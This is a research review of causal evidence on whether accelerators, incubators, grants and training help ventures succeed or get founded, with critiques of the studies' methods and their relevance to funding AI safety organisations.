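Employees can become better at their jobs even if their startup fails. In *Managerial Springboards*, González-Uribe, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) used Colombian social security records to follow employees of the ValleE applicants until June 2022. The main comparisons cover 195 people who were working at the startups in 2015, and again rely on the luck of which startups were assigned more generous judges.

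Admission raised these employees' later monthly wages by about 14% (standard error 4 points), or roughly $500 to $600 a year. It also raised their chance of reaching a typical manager's salary by 46 points (standard error 18). It had no clear effect on the share of time they spent in formal work.

Admission also raised the earnings of employees whose startups had closed, by about 13% (standard error 6 points), compared with 19% where the startup was still operating. A separate analysis of LinkedIn profiles from across the Americas matched 6,401 employees of accelerated startups with similar people elsewhere and also found gains after closures. However, it estimated wages from job descriptions, and matching cannot rule out that accelerators had picked startups with more promising staff.

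The Colombian estimates are probably less precise than they look. Everyone at a startup shares its luck with judges, and only 16 admitted and 51 rejected startups appear in the payroll records. The published standard errors don't account for this clustering, so they are calculated as if the data contained more independent evidence than they do. Still, the study identifies a benefit that a count of surviving organisations would miss. If an AI safety nonprofit trains a good research manager and then fails, the field may still gain when another nonprofit hires that person. That depends on the manager staying in the field, and we can't estimate how likely that is from wage records in Cali.

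### Why this says less about founding

Together, the Chilean and Colombian studies give moderate support to the claim that advice, accountability and introductions can improve existing ventures, at least promising ones. They provide much weaker evidence that such programmes cause people to found organisations.

This is true even though not every applicant already had a company. In Chile, 22% of the ventures whose stage is known were only concepts. In Colombia, 72 of the 135 applicants had not yet registered a business. But ValleE's effects were stronger for existing businesses than for ideas, and schooling in Chile had no detectable effect on survival. Gonzalez-Uribe and Hmaddi note that accelerators tend to help promising ventures grow and lead weaker ones to close sooner. A programme could be useful in both ways without increasing the number of organisations.

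In the Colombian payroll records, 46% of admitted applicants appear as formal employers at some point from 2015 to mid-2022, against 51% of rejected applicants. If admission had turned many ideas into working businesses, the share should have been higher among admitted applicants. This is a rough check, because with only 35 admitted applicants the comparison could easily miss a real effect in either direction, and some businesses may have hired people informally.

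The Chilean survey also shows how a study of ventures can miss newly founded organisations. It counted a venture as having survived only if it was still operating and the founder still worked there. Founders who had closed their company and started another, or turned it into a different start-up, counted as failures. A funder who wants more AI safety organisations might count these founders as successes.

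Both studies also include only people who had already thought of a venture and applied for help with it. They leave out people who would make good founders but have no venture idea or co-founder, and the case for an incubator rests largely on helping those people.

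## Do the leading private accelerators improve the ventures they admit?

Most private accelerators judge each application as a whole instead of scoring it, so researchers cannot do what they did in Chile and compare ventures on either side of a numeric cut-off. The closest substitute is to follow the finalists that an accelerator turned down.

### Finalists who got in and finalists who did not

Hallen and colleagues obtained confidential applicant records from three well-regarded American accelerators, which they call B, E and X. The records cover four cohorts from 2011 and 2012, two of them at E. Out of more than 3,100 applicants, the accelerators admitted 45 and rejected 217 that had reached the second-to-last round, usually after video calls and an in-person interview. Directors considered these 217 almost indistinguishable from the ventures they admitted.

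The correlations in the paper imply that, by the summer of 2014, 36 of the 44 participants with full data (82%) were still operating or had found a buyer, compared with 96 of 191 near misses (50%).

Even among finalists, though, the accelerators had favoured some kinds of venture. Finalists whose founders had raised venture capital before had a 69% chance of taking part, compared with 14% for the rest. To adjust for such differences, Hallen and colleagues used *inverse-probability weighting*. They first estimated each finalist's chance of taking part, $p$, from recorded facts such as its web traffic, its founders' education and careers, and whether they worked on it full-time. They then gave each venture a weight:

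$$w=\frac{1}{p}\ \text{for a participant},\qquad w=\frac{1}{1-p}\ \text{for a near miss.}$$

Suppose that 20 finalists have raised venture capital before and 200 have not, and that an accelerator admits 14 of the 20 and 28 of the 200. Each of the 14 counts 1/0.7 times, so together they represent 20 ventures. Each of the 28 counts 1/0.14 times, so together they represent 200. Weighted by their own rejection rates in the same way, the 6 and 172 near misses also represent 20 and 200. The admitted ventures and the near misses now have the same mix of fundraising histories, so a difference in their results can't come from that.

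The table shows the estimates after this weighting and further adjustment for the same facts. The two employee estimates for X and for E in 2011, and the funding estimate for E in 2011, are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Effect of taking part | B, 2012 | E, 2012 | X, 2012 | E, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 12 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Still operating or sold, points | +26 | +32 | +35 | +21 |
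| More than ten employees, if still independent, points | +75 | +31 | +1 | +12 |
| Money raised afterwards | +171% | +47% | +47% | +9% |
| Web traffic a year later | +917% | +705% | +88% | −33% |

The funding percentages seem to apply to the amount raised plus $1 million, rather than the amount raised alone. Most of these ventures raised little or nothing, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers must have added something to each amount before taking logs. The reported averages are consistent with an added $1 million. If so, a venture that would otherwise have raised nothing would raise about $1.7 million after attending B, and about $470,000 after attending X or the 2012 cohort at E.

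The paper also overstates its precision. It reports a standard error of 3 points for B's 26-point effect on survival. But B had only 12 participants, 10 of whom survived, and ordinary sampling variation in groups of this size would give a standard error of about 13 points. The published figure is so small because the calculation treats each cohort's participants as a single cluster, and the usual formula is unreliable when all the participants behind an estimate are in one cluster. Pooling the cohorts is safer, and shows that taking part raised survival by 28 points on average, with a standard error of at least 7, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

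However, chance could easily explain the differences between cohorts. There were ten participants in each year, so one or two unusually successful companies could produce them. E's directors thought their programme had improved over time, which also fits its better results in 2012.

Participants in the three 2012 cohorts also reached funding milestones sooner. But only 35 of 231 ventures ever raised $500,000, too few for separate estimates by cohort. For E in 2012, the model's estimated rate of reaching that milestone is about 30 million times higher for participants than for near misses, almost certainly because no near miss in that pool raised that much.

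### Learning, sorting or signalling?

If the gain is real, it may have come from founders learning something useful or from investors treating admission as a mark of quality. Some of the gap could also exist because stronger ventures got into these accelerators.

Hallen and colleagues found some sorting between programmes. Finalists at B and X, for example, were more likely than E's 2011 finalists to include experienced founders and people working full-time. Within each pool of finalists, most recorded facts did little to predict who got in, so much of the sorting had probably happened earlier. The researchers also found no near miss that had joined a competing accelerator soon afterwards, which suggests that the accelerators made the final choice, not founders with several offers. However, 32 of the near misses later went through another accelerator, usually a lower-ranked one, so the estimates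 compare a place in one cohort with a mixture of no help and later help from another accelerator.

Hallen and colleagues found that admission did more for the fundraising of teams with an experienced founder or a website that already attracted visitors. A signal of quality should matter most for ventures about which investors know little, so if admission worked mainly as a signal, it should have helped these teams less. The researchers take this as evidence for learning. If they did add $1 million before taking logs, a team that would otherwise have raised nothing gained about $280,000 if all its founders were new to entrepreneurship and $1.4 million if at least one had experience.

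The test is weaker than it looks because its definition of signalling includes introductions to investors. Experienced founders may be better at turning an introduction into an investment, so signalling could also help experienced teams more. The result is evidence against the idea that admission is only a credential for unknown founders, but it doesn't show that founders learned anything.

The researchers also asked whether admission helped ventures by making founders try harder. Admission led more founders to work full-time, but this did not seem to explain the better results. Changes to the ventures' websites, which the researchers used as a sign that founders had learned how to address their customers, did not seem to explain them either.

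### What founders said they learned

More direct evidence of learning comes from 70 interviews with founders, directors and mentors at eight early American accelerators, including B and E. Some founders had learned general skills, such as how to pitch or read an investment contract. Others had changed their plans. Two founders at B disagreed about whether to sell to universities or companies. Mentors told them repeatedly that they would not raise money in higher education, so they switched to companies, and one of them left.

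Hallen and colleagues think the second kind of learning matters more, because experienced founders already have the general skills and still seemed to benefit. They attribute this learning to consultation that is broad, intensive and paced. At B, founders typically met up to 75 mentors and spoke to hundreds of potential customers. One founder elsewhere described "six meetings a day, six days a week, for six weeks". Regular check-ins then pushed teams to turn the advice into decisions. Five of the eight accelerators worked this way, while one was less intensive and two much less so.

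Using interviews from eight accelerators, Cohen, Bingham and Hallen (2022), in *The Role of Accelerator Designs in Mitigating Bounded Rationality in New Ventures*, identify three choices that seemed to help:

- **Holding the meetings early and close together.** At one accelerator, 145 mentors held 740 meetings in a month, or about 74 per company. At another, founders had about five mentor meetings in three months. A founder who hears one opinion can't tell whether to trust it, but patterns emerge after dozens. Early meetings also delay product development until the team has a strategy, which saves rework.
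- **Making teams show each other their progress.** Founders who thought they were ahead found out that they weren't, and could see which of their peers' methods worked.
- **Giving every team the same schedule.** Founders often don't know what they need to learn, so they skip useful sessions if they can.

These explanations are plausible, but the interviews can't establish them. The researchers deliberately interviewed founders whose ventures had done well and founders whose ventures had done badly, and either group might credit or blame the programme for results that had other causes. The comparison of finalists can't establish the explanations either. B and E both ran intensive programmes, and X was not among the eight accelerators in the interviews, so the comparison includes no programme known to be less intensive. Nobody has shown that intensity explains why some cohorts gained more than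 others.

The advice may also suit some ventures better than others. Hallen and colleagues doubt that so much consultation would help where the main uncertainty is technical, as in drug development. An AI safety team deciding which customers need its monitoring tool resembles the companies they studied, but a team that doesn't yet know whether its monitoring method works may need time to work on it more than it needs another mentor.

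Good mentors are also scarce. *Do accelerators really work?*, an article from Bingham's business school, UNC Kenan-Flagler, points out that if accelerators multiply, some will have to use less experienced mentors. Results from a few early accelerators may therefore not apply to later ones, and a field as small as AI safety could quickly run out of good mentors.

### Faster to money, and faster to close

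Hallen and colleagues also gathered public data on eight accelerators that they could name, including Y Combinator, Techstars and Seedcamp. They matched graduates that had raised venture capital with similar companies that had raised it without an accelerator. In any given month, graduates of Y Combinator were 136% more likely than their matches to raise their first round, and graduates of 500 Startups were 204% more likely. Graduates of seven of the eight accelerators raised their first round faster than their matches. But every company in this comparison eventually raised venture capital, so it can show only that accelerators bring funding forward, not that they cause companies to get funding they would never have had.

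Accelerators may also cause companies to fail sooner. *How Do Accelerators Impact the Performance of High-Technology Ventures?* (Yu, 2020) compared about 900 companies from 13 accelerators with 900 matched companies that had not attended one. The accelerated companies closed earlier and more often, and those that closed had raised less money.

Yu argues that this can be a benefit. Founders start out unsure whether their company is any good, and an accelerator gives them information about its chances. Those who get bad news can stop before they spend more of other people's money. One founder interviewed by Hallen and colleagues described learning that "we just didn't have the best idea."

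Suppose a company will fail with or without an accelerator. Without one, it closes after three years, having spent $1 million; with one, it closes after a year, having spent $200,000. The accelerator has saved the founders two years and the investors $800,000, but anyone counting survivors after two years would conclude that it had caused the company to fail.

The same figures could also arise if accelerators admitted riskier companies than the ones Yu matched them with. Yu found further support in a separate sample of rejected applicants, which makes this less likely. Winston Smith and Hannigan (2015) similarly found that graduates of leading accelerators were more likely either to sell their company or to close it than start-ups backed by angel investors, who are individuals investing their own money. Angels also choose and advise companies, so that study compares two kinds of support.

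Yu's survival result is the opposite of the result for the finalists at B, E and X, but both could be right. Bad news leads some companies to close and good advice saves others, and the balance may differ between three leading accelerators and a wider group of 13. It may also depend on when researchers measure survival. Survival is therefore a poor measure of an accelerator's quality unless researchers also assess whether the companies that closed deserved to continue.

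### Hundreds of programmes in one database

Leading American accelerators are a small and unusual group. In *Poised for growth*, Assenova and Amit (2024) applied the same kind of weighting to a global database of 23,364 applicants to 408 accelerators between 2013 and 2019, with about 70% of the ventures and programmes outside the United States and Canada. Among the 8,580 ventures that had passed a first screening, they compared the 4,020 that went through an accelerator with the rest, using results from a year later.

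Participants were 3.4 percentage points more likely to have raised venture capital, in a sample where only about 3% had done so. They also had about 24% more full-time employees and higher revenue. Assenova and Amit report that participants raised $1.8 million more, but they misread a logarithm. Their estimate of 0.588 means that participants raised 1.8 times as much, and even that multiple means little when most ventures raised nothing. They acknowledge in a footnote that their estimates partly reflect which ventures applied, which the accelerators chose and which took part.

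They also compared programme designs. Ventures raised more money after programmes whose cohorts mixed industries and kinds of business, and earned more revenue after programmes whose founders had more education and industry experience. Programmes that offered pitching events, seed funding or a longer stay had better results on most measures. A taught curriculum seemed to help founders without advanced degrees but did little for those who had them.

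Some of the estimates for programme design are impossible. Taken literally, they imply that attending a programme that offers seed funding raises a venture's chance of getting venture capital by 94.5 percentage points and multiplies the amount it raises by more than a trillion. This is probably because the model adjusts separately for every programme, which leaves almost nothing from which to estimate the effect of a feature that all of a programme's participants share. The estimate of the average effect of taking part doesn't have this problem, because each programme has both participants and non-participants. A better model would still mix the effects of design with differences between founders, because programmes that offer money probably attract different founders.

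*Accelerating emergence*, by Kher, Yang and Newbert (corrected in 2023), studied 7,185 ventures that had applied to 383 accelerators. These were companies with a social mission, which makes them perhaps the nearest equivalent in this literature to AI safety companies. The study used the same database as Assenova and Amit, so it is not independent confirmation.

Instead of weighting every venture, they used *matching*, which works in three steps:

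1. Estimate each venture's chance of admission from recorded facts. Here these included its age, sector and region, the team's education, and its funding, revenue and staff when it applied.
2. Pair each accelerated venture with the rejected one whose estimated chance was closest, and set aside rejected ventures that match nobody.
3. Compare the pairs a year later.

Accelerated ventures had about 13% more full-time employees than their matches, and also more revenue and outside funding. The results varied between subgroups:

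| Ventures | More funding | More revenue | More employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than two years old | Yes | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| More than two years old | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All founders men | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All founders women | Yes | No clear effect | Yes |
| Men and women | Yes | Yes | No clear effect |
| In OECD countries (mostly rich) | Yes | Yes | No clear effect |
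| Elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For incubators, the first row matters most because it suggests that accelerators help very young ventures raise money without yet helping them grow. But Kher and colleagues report no test of whether the subgroups differ. An effect can be clear in one group and unclear in another just because the second is smaller or more varied.

Their claim to have found a causal effect is also too strong. They say they have dealt with selection because the results hold whether they estimate the effect on accelerated ventures or on rejected ones. But both estimates use the same recorded facts to decide which ventures are alike, so any important fact missing from the data would bias both. They also count a venture as accelerated only if it completed the programme, and leaving out dropouts could make accelerators look better than they are. Only 9,567 of the 23,364 applicants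 in the database answered the follow-up survey, which could bias the results in either direction.

### What the selectors saw and the data did not

Weighting and matching can make two groups alike only on recorded facts. An interviewer may notice that a founder answers hard questions well, or that two co-founders dislike each other. If such unrecorded impressions predict success and influence admission, part of the programme's apparent effect will be due to selection.

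Weighting can make this worse. In the example with 220 finalists, a venture with a 14% chance of admission counts about seven times if it gets in. Such a venture looked weak on paper, so it probably impressed the selectors in some way that the data don't show.

The bell-curve model used earlier for a pool of 1,000 applicants gives a rough idea of how much this matters for the finalists at B, E and X. If the directors' final judgements correlated at 0.3 with survival, accelerators that had no effect would still show a gap of about 21 points between participants and near misses. With a correlation of 0.15, the gap would be about 10 points. The actual gap before weighting was 32 points. The lower correlation is more plausible, because all the finalists had already passed several rounds and the directors struggled to choose between them. Selection probably explains a substantial part of the gap,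 but it could explain all of it only if the directors were unusually perceptive.

By this standard, the comparison of finalists is the most convincing of these studies, because only the last decision separates participants from near misses. Assenova and Amit's study comes next. Its comparison group had passed a first screening, but the estimates still include the effect of whatever the selectors learned after that. Kher and colleagues compare participants with rejected applicants in general, so impressions that selectors formed at any stage but didn't record could affect the results. Yu's main comparison and the one with angel-backed companies are weaker still, since founders who never applied may differ from those who did, though Yu's check on rejected applicants helps.

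All of these studies do less to remove hidden selection than the study in Colombia, where the luck of drawing generous judges changed who got in. A large sample doesn't solve this problem. Assenova and Amit studied about 90 times as many participants as Hallen and colleagues, which greatly reduces the role of chance but gives no information about what happened in the interviews.

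## Does support bring organisations into existence that would not have been founded?

A lottery assigns support by chance, so what selectors saw in an interview can't bias the comparison. Two large lotteries, one in Nigeria and one in the United States, included thousands of people who wanted to start a business but did not yet have one. They can therefore be used to test whether support causes people to found businesses. Most accelerator studies can't test this because they begin with existing ventures.

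To tell the organisations a programme created from those it only brought forward, researchers have to follow both groups for years. Let $F_1(t)$ be the share of supported applicants who have founded something within $t$ months, and $F_0(t)$ the share of unsupported applicants who have. The gap is

$$G(t)=F_1(t)-F_0(t).$$

If support creates organisations, the gap between the shares of supported and unsupported applicants who have launched one will last, but if support only speeds up launches, the gap will close as the unsupported group catches up. Suppose that 40 of 100 supported applicants launch in month 6, and 40 of 100 unsupported applicants launch in month 18. A survey in month 12 would show a gap of 40 percentage points, and a survey in month 24 would show none.

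### Grants in Nigeria

The Nigerian lottery was part of YouWiN!, the business plan competition whose judges struggled to identify the best firms. The highest-scoring plans won automatically. A random draw then picked 729 more winners from 1,841 semi-finalists, of whom 1,300 wanted to start a firm and 541 to expand one (McKenzie 2017, *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*). Winners received about $50,000 on average in four instalments, and the last two depended on meeting modest sales and hiring targets. All the semi-finalists had already taken a four-day training course, so the lottery mainly measured the effect of the money.

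Three years after applying, 54% of the would-be founders who lost the draw were running a business, compared with 91% of those who won. So of every 100 winners, about 54 would have had a business anyway and about 37 had one because of the grant. If the government had credited the grant with every winner's business, it would have overstated the effect by a factor of about two and a half.

Among applicants who already had a firm, winning raised the survival rate from 76% to 96%. The effect was smaller partly because most of these firms would have survived without help.

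The new firms were operating businesses with employees. Would-be founders who won employed 5.2 more workers on average than those who lost, who averaged 3.8. About 34% of winners had a firm with at least ten workers, compared with 11% of losers. Because founders might exaggerate in a survey, interviewers also counted the workers they could see, and found about three times as many at winners' premises as at losers'.

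McKenzie surveyed the winners and losers again in 2016, more than three years after the last payment and during a severe recession. The grants' effect on the share of would-be founders running a business had shrunk from 37 percentage points to 24. The gap narrowed because some winners had closed their businesses rather than because losers had caught up. The share of losers running a business barely changed across the four surveys (55%, 57%, 54% and 53%). Most of the grants' effect therefore seems to have been to create businesses that would not otherwise have been founded. However, the surveys recorded only who was running a business at the time, so they could have missed losers who started one and closed it between surveys.

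McKenzie found no sign that firms which exist only because of a grant are worse than the rest. The additional firms had a similar spread of productivity to the losers' firms, and their owners had similar education and ability. Profits varied too much between firms to measure the effect on average profits well.

Winners used the grant to buy equipment and stock and to hire people. They were no more confident than losers, no more likely to have a mentor and no better connected to other business owners. In any year, fewer than 3% of the would-be founders who lost received a formal loan, and fewer than 3% received an equity investment. Most of these people had nowhere else to get that much money.

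### Training in the United States

Project GATE (Growing America Through Entrepreneurship) was a trial of free business training run by two US government agencies. Between 2003 and 2005 it randomly offered half of about 4,200 applicants classes and individual advice, at a cost of about $1,300 a person. Almost anyone who wanted to start or grow a business could apply. About 55% of applicants were unemployed, and a fifth already owned a business.

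*Behind the GATE Experiment* (Fairlie, Karlan and Zinman, 2014) found that training raised business ownership by 13 percentage points, from 36% to 49%, after six months. After 18 months the estimated effect was 7 points and no longer statistically significant. After five years the groups with and without training owned businesses at nearly the same rate.

These figures estimate the effect of taking training, which is larger than the effect of being offered it. Within six months, 81% of people with an offer had received some training, but so had 44% of those without one, who found it elsewhere. The offer therefore raised the share of people who trained by only 37 percentage points. The 13-point estimate is in effect the gap in outcomes between the two groups, about 5 points, divided by 0.37, as in a fuzzy regression discontinuity.

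The table shows the simple gaps in the two trials. The GATE figures come from the government's official evaluation, *Growing America Through Entrepreneurship* (Benus, Shen and colleagues, 2009), which adjusted the data slightly differently.

| Trial and outcome | Time since applying | With support | Without | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouWiN! would-be founders running a business | 1 year | 77% | 55% | 22 |
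| | 2 years | 93% | 57% | 36 |
| | 3 years | 91% | 54% | 37 |
| | 5 years | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| GATE applicants owning a business | 6 months | 44% | 38% | 6 |
| | 18 months | 44% | 41% | 3 |
| | 5 years | 38% | 38% | 0 |

A gap in current ownership could close because the extra businesses failed, so it also matters whether people had ever owned one. By 18 months, 55% of people with an offer had owned a business at some point since applying, compared with 49% of those without one. By five years, the figures were 63% and 61%. Among people who started a new business, those with an offer took an average of 11.0 months to start it, and those without one took 13.1. The difference between the two groups in the share who had started a business appeared at about month 3, grew until about month 25 and had almost disappeared by month 50.

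This pattern fits the offer leading people to start businesses sooner. The two-month difference measures that effect only roughly, because it leaves out everyone who never started a business, and the offer may have changed who did. The trial also can't rule out that GATE created some businesses. With 2,450 people in the final survey, the margin of error on the gap in ownership is about 4 percentage points either way, so the offer might have permanently raised ownership by 2 or 3 points.

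The two analyses disagree about whether GATE was worthwhile. Benus and colleagues concluded that its benefits exceeded its costs, even though the costs they could measure exceeded the benefits by $1,707 a person. They also found that businesses lasted 32.5 months in the group offered GATE, against 30.0 in the other group. But businesses that start two months earlier have two more months to run before the last survey, which could explain most of that difference. Fairlie and colleagues included people who never started a business, and found no effect on the total time people spent as owners, or on sales, hiring or household income at any point. Their conclusion is more convincing because they compared the full groups formed by the lottery.

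GATE can also be used to check the weighting and matching methods that researchers have used to study accelerators. Fairlie and colleagues compared applicants without an offer who found training elsewhere with those who didn't. The trained group did much better, even after controlling for income, credit history, personality and experience in a family business. Applicants who were offered training by lottery had nothing like this advantage over those who weren't, so most of it probably came from more determined people seeking out training.

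### Training that leads founders to stop

Some training may reduce the number of organisations. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined four randomised trials covering 759 firms in Milan, Turin and London. The training taught founders to work like scientists by setting out a theory of the problem they wanted to solve, deriving predictions from it, testing them and then deciding whether to continue. For instance, someone planning to sell forecasting software to restaurants might first check whether restaurants waste food because they misjudge demand.

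Founders who received this training were more likely to abandon their idea. They were also more likely to make one or two major changes to their customers or product, rather than none or more than two. The first of the four trials had only 116 founders, too few to detect the effect on abandonment consistently, but the effect appeared in all three later trials.

Camuffo and colleagues suggest that the method helps founders search for better ideas, which should make them more likely to continue, but also makes them more sceptical of the ideas they have, which should make them more likely to stop. Since more of them stopped, scepticism seems to have had the larger effect.

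They regard abandoning ideas as a benefit, much as Yu did when accelerated companies closed early, and they also report that the trained firms performed better. The benefit is plausible, but nobody can observe how an abandoned idea would have turned out.

### Who gains most?

Support should create the most organisations among people who have few other ways to become founders. *The Impact of Entrepreneurship Programs on Minorities*, by Lyons and Zhang, seems to fit this idea. It compares 179 finalists whom a North American training and incubation programme for undergraduates admitted between 2011 and 2015 with 156 whom it rejected.

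Admission had no clear effect on whether white men were working with a start-up when the researchers checked, but it raised the chance by 28 percentage points for women and 19 points for non-white students. It did, however, make white men 23 points more likely to have worked with a start-up after the programme and then left. Lyons and Zhang suggest that the programme may have given white men early access to contacts and money they would have found eventually.

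The results don't quite show that rejected white men caught up with admitted ones. If they had, the two groups should have been about equally likely to have ever worked with a start-up. But admitted white men were 23 points more likely to have worked with one and left, and almost equally likely to still be working in one, so a smaller share of the rejected men had ever tried it. The programme may have persuaded more white men to try start-ups without persuading them to stay.

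The study also counts working for someone else's start-up or for a venture capital firm, so its results are weak evidence about founding in particular. Lyons and Zhang describe their estimates as correlations because interviewers chose whom to admit. Their companion paper, *Who does (not) benefit from entrepreneurship programs?* (2018), found smaller gains for students who had already founded a technology company. Other kinds of entrepreneurial experience made no such difference. This supports the narrower claim that a programme adds less for people who have already done what it teaches.

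Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether support helps disadvantaged groups. In GATE, Fairlie and colleagues found no lasting benefit for women, ethnic minorities or people with bad credit. The official evaluation found that the offer made men 7 percentage points more likely to own a business at some point in the five years, with no gain for women, though it tested so many groups that this could be chance. OpenResearch's *Entrepreneurship* reports that a trial of cash payments produced no significant rise in entrepreneurial activity on average, but by the third year Black recipients were about 9 percentage points more likely to say they had started or helped to start a business. *Overcoming barriers* (Dutt, 2026), a study of 1,417 ventures, found that accelerators for social ventures gave women no advantage in less egalitarian places and sometimes put them at a disadvantage.

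Gender and ethnicity are therefore poor guides to who needs a programme. It would be more useful for an incubator to ask what each applicant lacks to found an organisation, and whether they could get it elsewhere.

### Money, training and time

The clearest evidence that support creates organisations comes from large grants to people who had a plan but couldn't finance it. Extra training mostly led people to start businesses sooner than they otherwise would have. McKenzie also cites a small competition in Ghana that gave its winners individual training but no cash, and had no significant effect on their firms' growth.

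YouWiN! and GATE differed in too many ways for their results to show that money works and training doesn't. YouWiN! spent about 37 times as much on each winner as GATE spent on each person it offered training. GATE's offer added only about nine hours of training in the first six months, far less than a three-month incubator provides. YouWiN!'s Nigerian winners had also taken a course and written a detailed plan, and the grants might have done less for people who had not.

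A comparison between programmes can reverse depending on when researchers measure the results. GATE cost about $1,300 per offer, and after six months business ownership was 6 percentage points higher among people who received an offer, which works out to about $22,000 for each additional owner. YouWiN! had committed almost $230,000 in grants for each additional firm after one year, so GATE looked ten times cheaper. The figure for YouWiN! was about $130,000 after three years and $200,000 after five. By then GATE had no measurable effect on ownership, so its cost per additional owner could not be calculated. Similarly, an incubator that surveys its alumni after six months could look very effective even if all of them would have founded something within two years without it.

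None of these trials tested co-founder matching, so they don't show that it creates organisations. There is no good reason to assume that it would work like a few hours of business advice.

### How far is this from an AI safety nonprofit?

The Nigerian founders planned businesses such as poultry farms, factories and software companies, where a grant could buy equipment or stock that kept producing income after the money ran out. A research nonprofit spends most of its money on salaries, so it needs another grant when one ends. The survival of so many Nigerian firms three years after their last payment is therefore weak evidence that a nonprofit would survive on a single grant.

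AI safety founders who miss one grant can often turn to other funders or programmes more easily than YouWiN! applicants could, so each grant will probably create fewer organisations than a YouWiN! grant did. The Nigerian result may be a better guide for founders whom the usual funders don't know, or who work in countries where those funders rarely make grants.

GATE resembles AI safety more closely in this respect, because 78% of the people without an offer had found some kind of help within five years. But about three-quarters of its businesses operated from the owner's home, and a similar share had no employees. Someone can start a business like that in a few weeks and close it just as easily. Founding a research organisation usually means leaving a good job and persuading other people to do the same, so fewer people may eventually found one without help.

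The undergraduates in Lyons and Zhang's study are probably more like AI safety founders, since they had passed a competitive selection and had other career options. The start-ups in Camuffo and colleagues' trials are also fairly similar to AI safety companies that sell monitoring or testing tools. The scientific method would be harder for a nonprofit to apply. A company can find out whether customers will pay, but a nonprofit may have to judge whether its research would reduce a risk that has not yet materialised, and a funder's willingness to pay for the research doesn't show that it would.

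## How much of the benefit is a signal to funders?

Near-miss comparisons and lotteries can show that admission to a programme caused an organisation to raise more money, but not whether this happened because the organisation learned from the programme or because funders took admission as a sign that it was already good (*signalling*).

### How admission can raise money by itself

A funder can't tell from a new team's proposal whether the founders get on, how they take criticism or whether they will give up in three months. An incubator that has interviewed them knows a little about these things, so funders can learn something from which teams it chooses.

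Suppose 100 teams apply to an incubator, and 20 of them would do good work if they had money. The incubator admits 20 teams, of which 10 are good. A funder who knows only which teams got in can work out that

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{admitted})=\tfrac{10}{20}=50\%,\qquad P(\text{good}\mid\text{rejected})=\tfrac{10}{80}=12.5\%.$$

Without the incubator, the funder would have estimated every team's chance of success at 20%. If it backs only teams with at least a 40% chance, it would have funded none of them, but it now funds all 20 admitted teams. The incubator caused those teams to raise money even if it taught them nothing.

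The incubator's 20th and 21st choices may be almost identical, but this funder gives the 20th a 50% chance and the 21st a 12.5% chance. A regression discontinuity compares these teams, so any effect it finds on fundraising includes the effect of the label. The same is true of a lottery, unless funders know that the winners were picked at random.

A demo day adds pressure to decide quickly, because an investor who waits may lose the deal to another investor. Investors quoted by AngelList, a platform for start-up investing, describe pooling their research with other funds at Y Combinator's Demo Day and relying heavily on the strength of the founding team. The date also helps founders because, as Y Combinator's *Aaron Harris on Fundraising and Meeting with Investors* points out, it forces them to stop building for a while and raise money.

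Raising money quickly isn't good evidence of a company's quality. An accelerator representative interviewed by Singapore Management University described narrowing 7,200 companies to between 130 and 150 for investors to meet, but warned that raising $2 million in two days was "not correlated to success". An accelerator's label can also raise the price that investors pay. *Startup Roundup #1* relays Y Combinator co-founder Paul Graham's argument that investors who complain about high Demo Day valuations are advertising the programme, since founders who attend give up less of their company. This benefits founders at investors' expense, and it can happen without any improvement in the company.

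### Why programmes share only good news

Accelerators learn things about their companies that investors would like to know, such as product delays and quarrels between founders. TechCabal's *Accelerators and information disclosure* (2024) describes how accelerators may play these down to attract investment.

Investors could treat an accelerator's silence about a company as bad news. In the model in *Portfolio size and information disclosure* (Kim and Wagman, 2014), this response can fail if most of the accelerator's companies are good and some of its signals are uninformative. The accelerator may then reveal only positive signals.

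An example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose 80% of a cohort is good, and the accelerator learns the truth about a random half of its companies. It praises the good ones it has identified, which are 40% of the cohort, and says nothing about the other 60%. That 60% is made up of the 50% it knows nothing about and the 10% it knows to be bad. Two-thirds of the unpraised companies are still good, so funders can't easily tell which ones are bad. If the accelerator had learned the truth about every company, funders could infer that any company it didn't praise was bad. If only 20% of the cohort were good, just 11% of the unpraised companies would be good, so the accelerator's silence would protect a bad company much less.

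Kim and Wagman also show that an accelerator with this strategy may want to sell its stakes early. A nonprofit AI safety incubator has no stakes to sell, but its own donors may judge it by how much its graduates raise, which would give it a similar reason not to disclose problems.

### Winning without being taught

Competitions for new ventures help isolate signalling because they judge ventures without putting them through months of training. In *Reducing Information Frictions in Venture Capital*, Howell (2017) studied 4,328 ventures in 87 American competitions. Founders pitched for 5 to 15 minutes, and an average of 17 judges scored them privately. Organisers usually published the winners but kept the ranks secret, except in 34 competitions where each venture was told its own rank.

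Howell compared ventures on either side of the cut-off for winning a round. Of all participants, 24% later raised outside money. The table shows how much winning added to a venture's chance of doing so.

| Ventures compared | Effect on later funding, points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 13 | 2.6 |
| One venture on each side of the cut-off | 16 | 4.6 |
| The same, without cash prize winners | 11 | 6.4 |
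| Two ventures on each side, without cash prize winners | 8.6 | 3.7 |
| Final rounds, without cash prize winners | 17 | 8.5 |
| Preliminary rounds, without those who went on to win the final | 8.5 | 3.4 |

Winning therefore seems to help even when it brings no cash. An extra $10,000 of prize money added only about one point. Howell also argues that winning helps most when there is no prize, but the evidence for this is weak. Removing prize winners lowers the estimates near the cut-off, and the 17-point figure for finals is too imprecise to distinguish from the 12 points for all final-round winners.

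Judges' ranks also predicted ventures' success in competitions that kept the ranks secret, so winning gave investors useful information. The judges or their firms invested in only 0.2% of the ventures they judged, so the funding rarely came from them. Encouraging founders to carry on probably explains little of the benefit, because winning raised survival by only about 5 percentage points and its effect on funding was similar whether or not founders learned their rank.

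These results don't prove that the label accounts for the whole benefit. The winner of a preliminary round also pitches again, to new people, and may improve with practice or meet someone useful. Howell's interpretation of the data changed between drafts. In the January 2018 version, Howell calls certification, meaning the signal of quality, the main mechanism. The June 2018 version, *Are New Venture Competitions Useful?*, says it "does not seem to be the primary one". The published paper, *Reducing information frictions in venture capital* (2020), returned to the earlier title and reports a 35% rise in outside funding.

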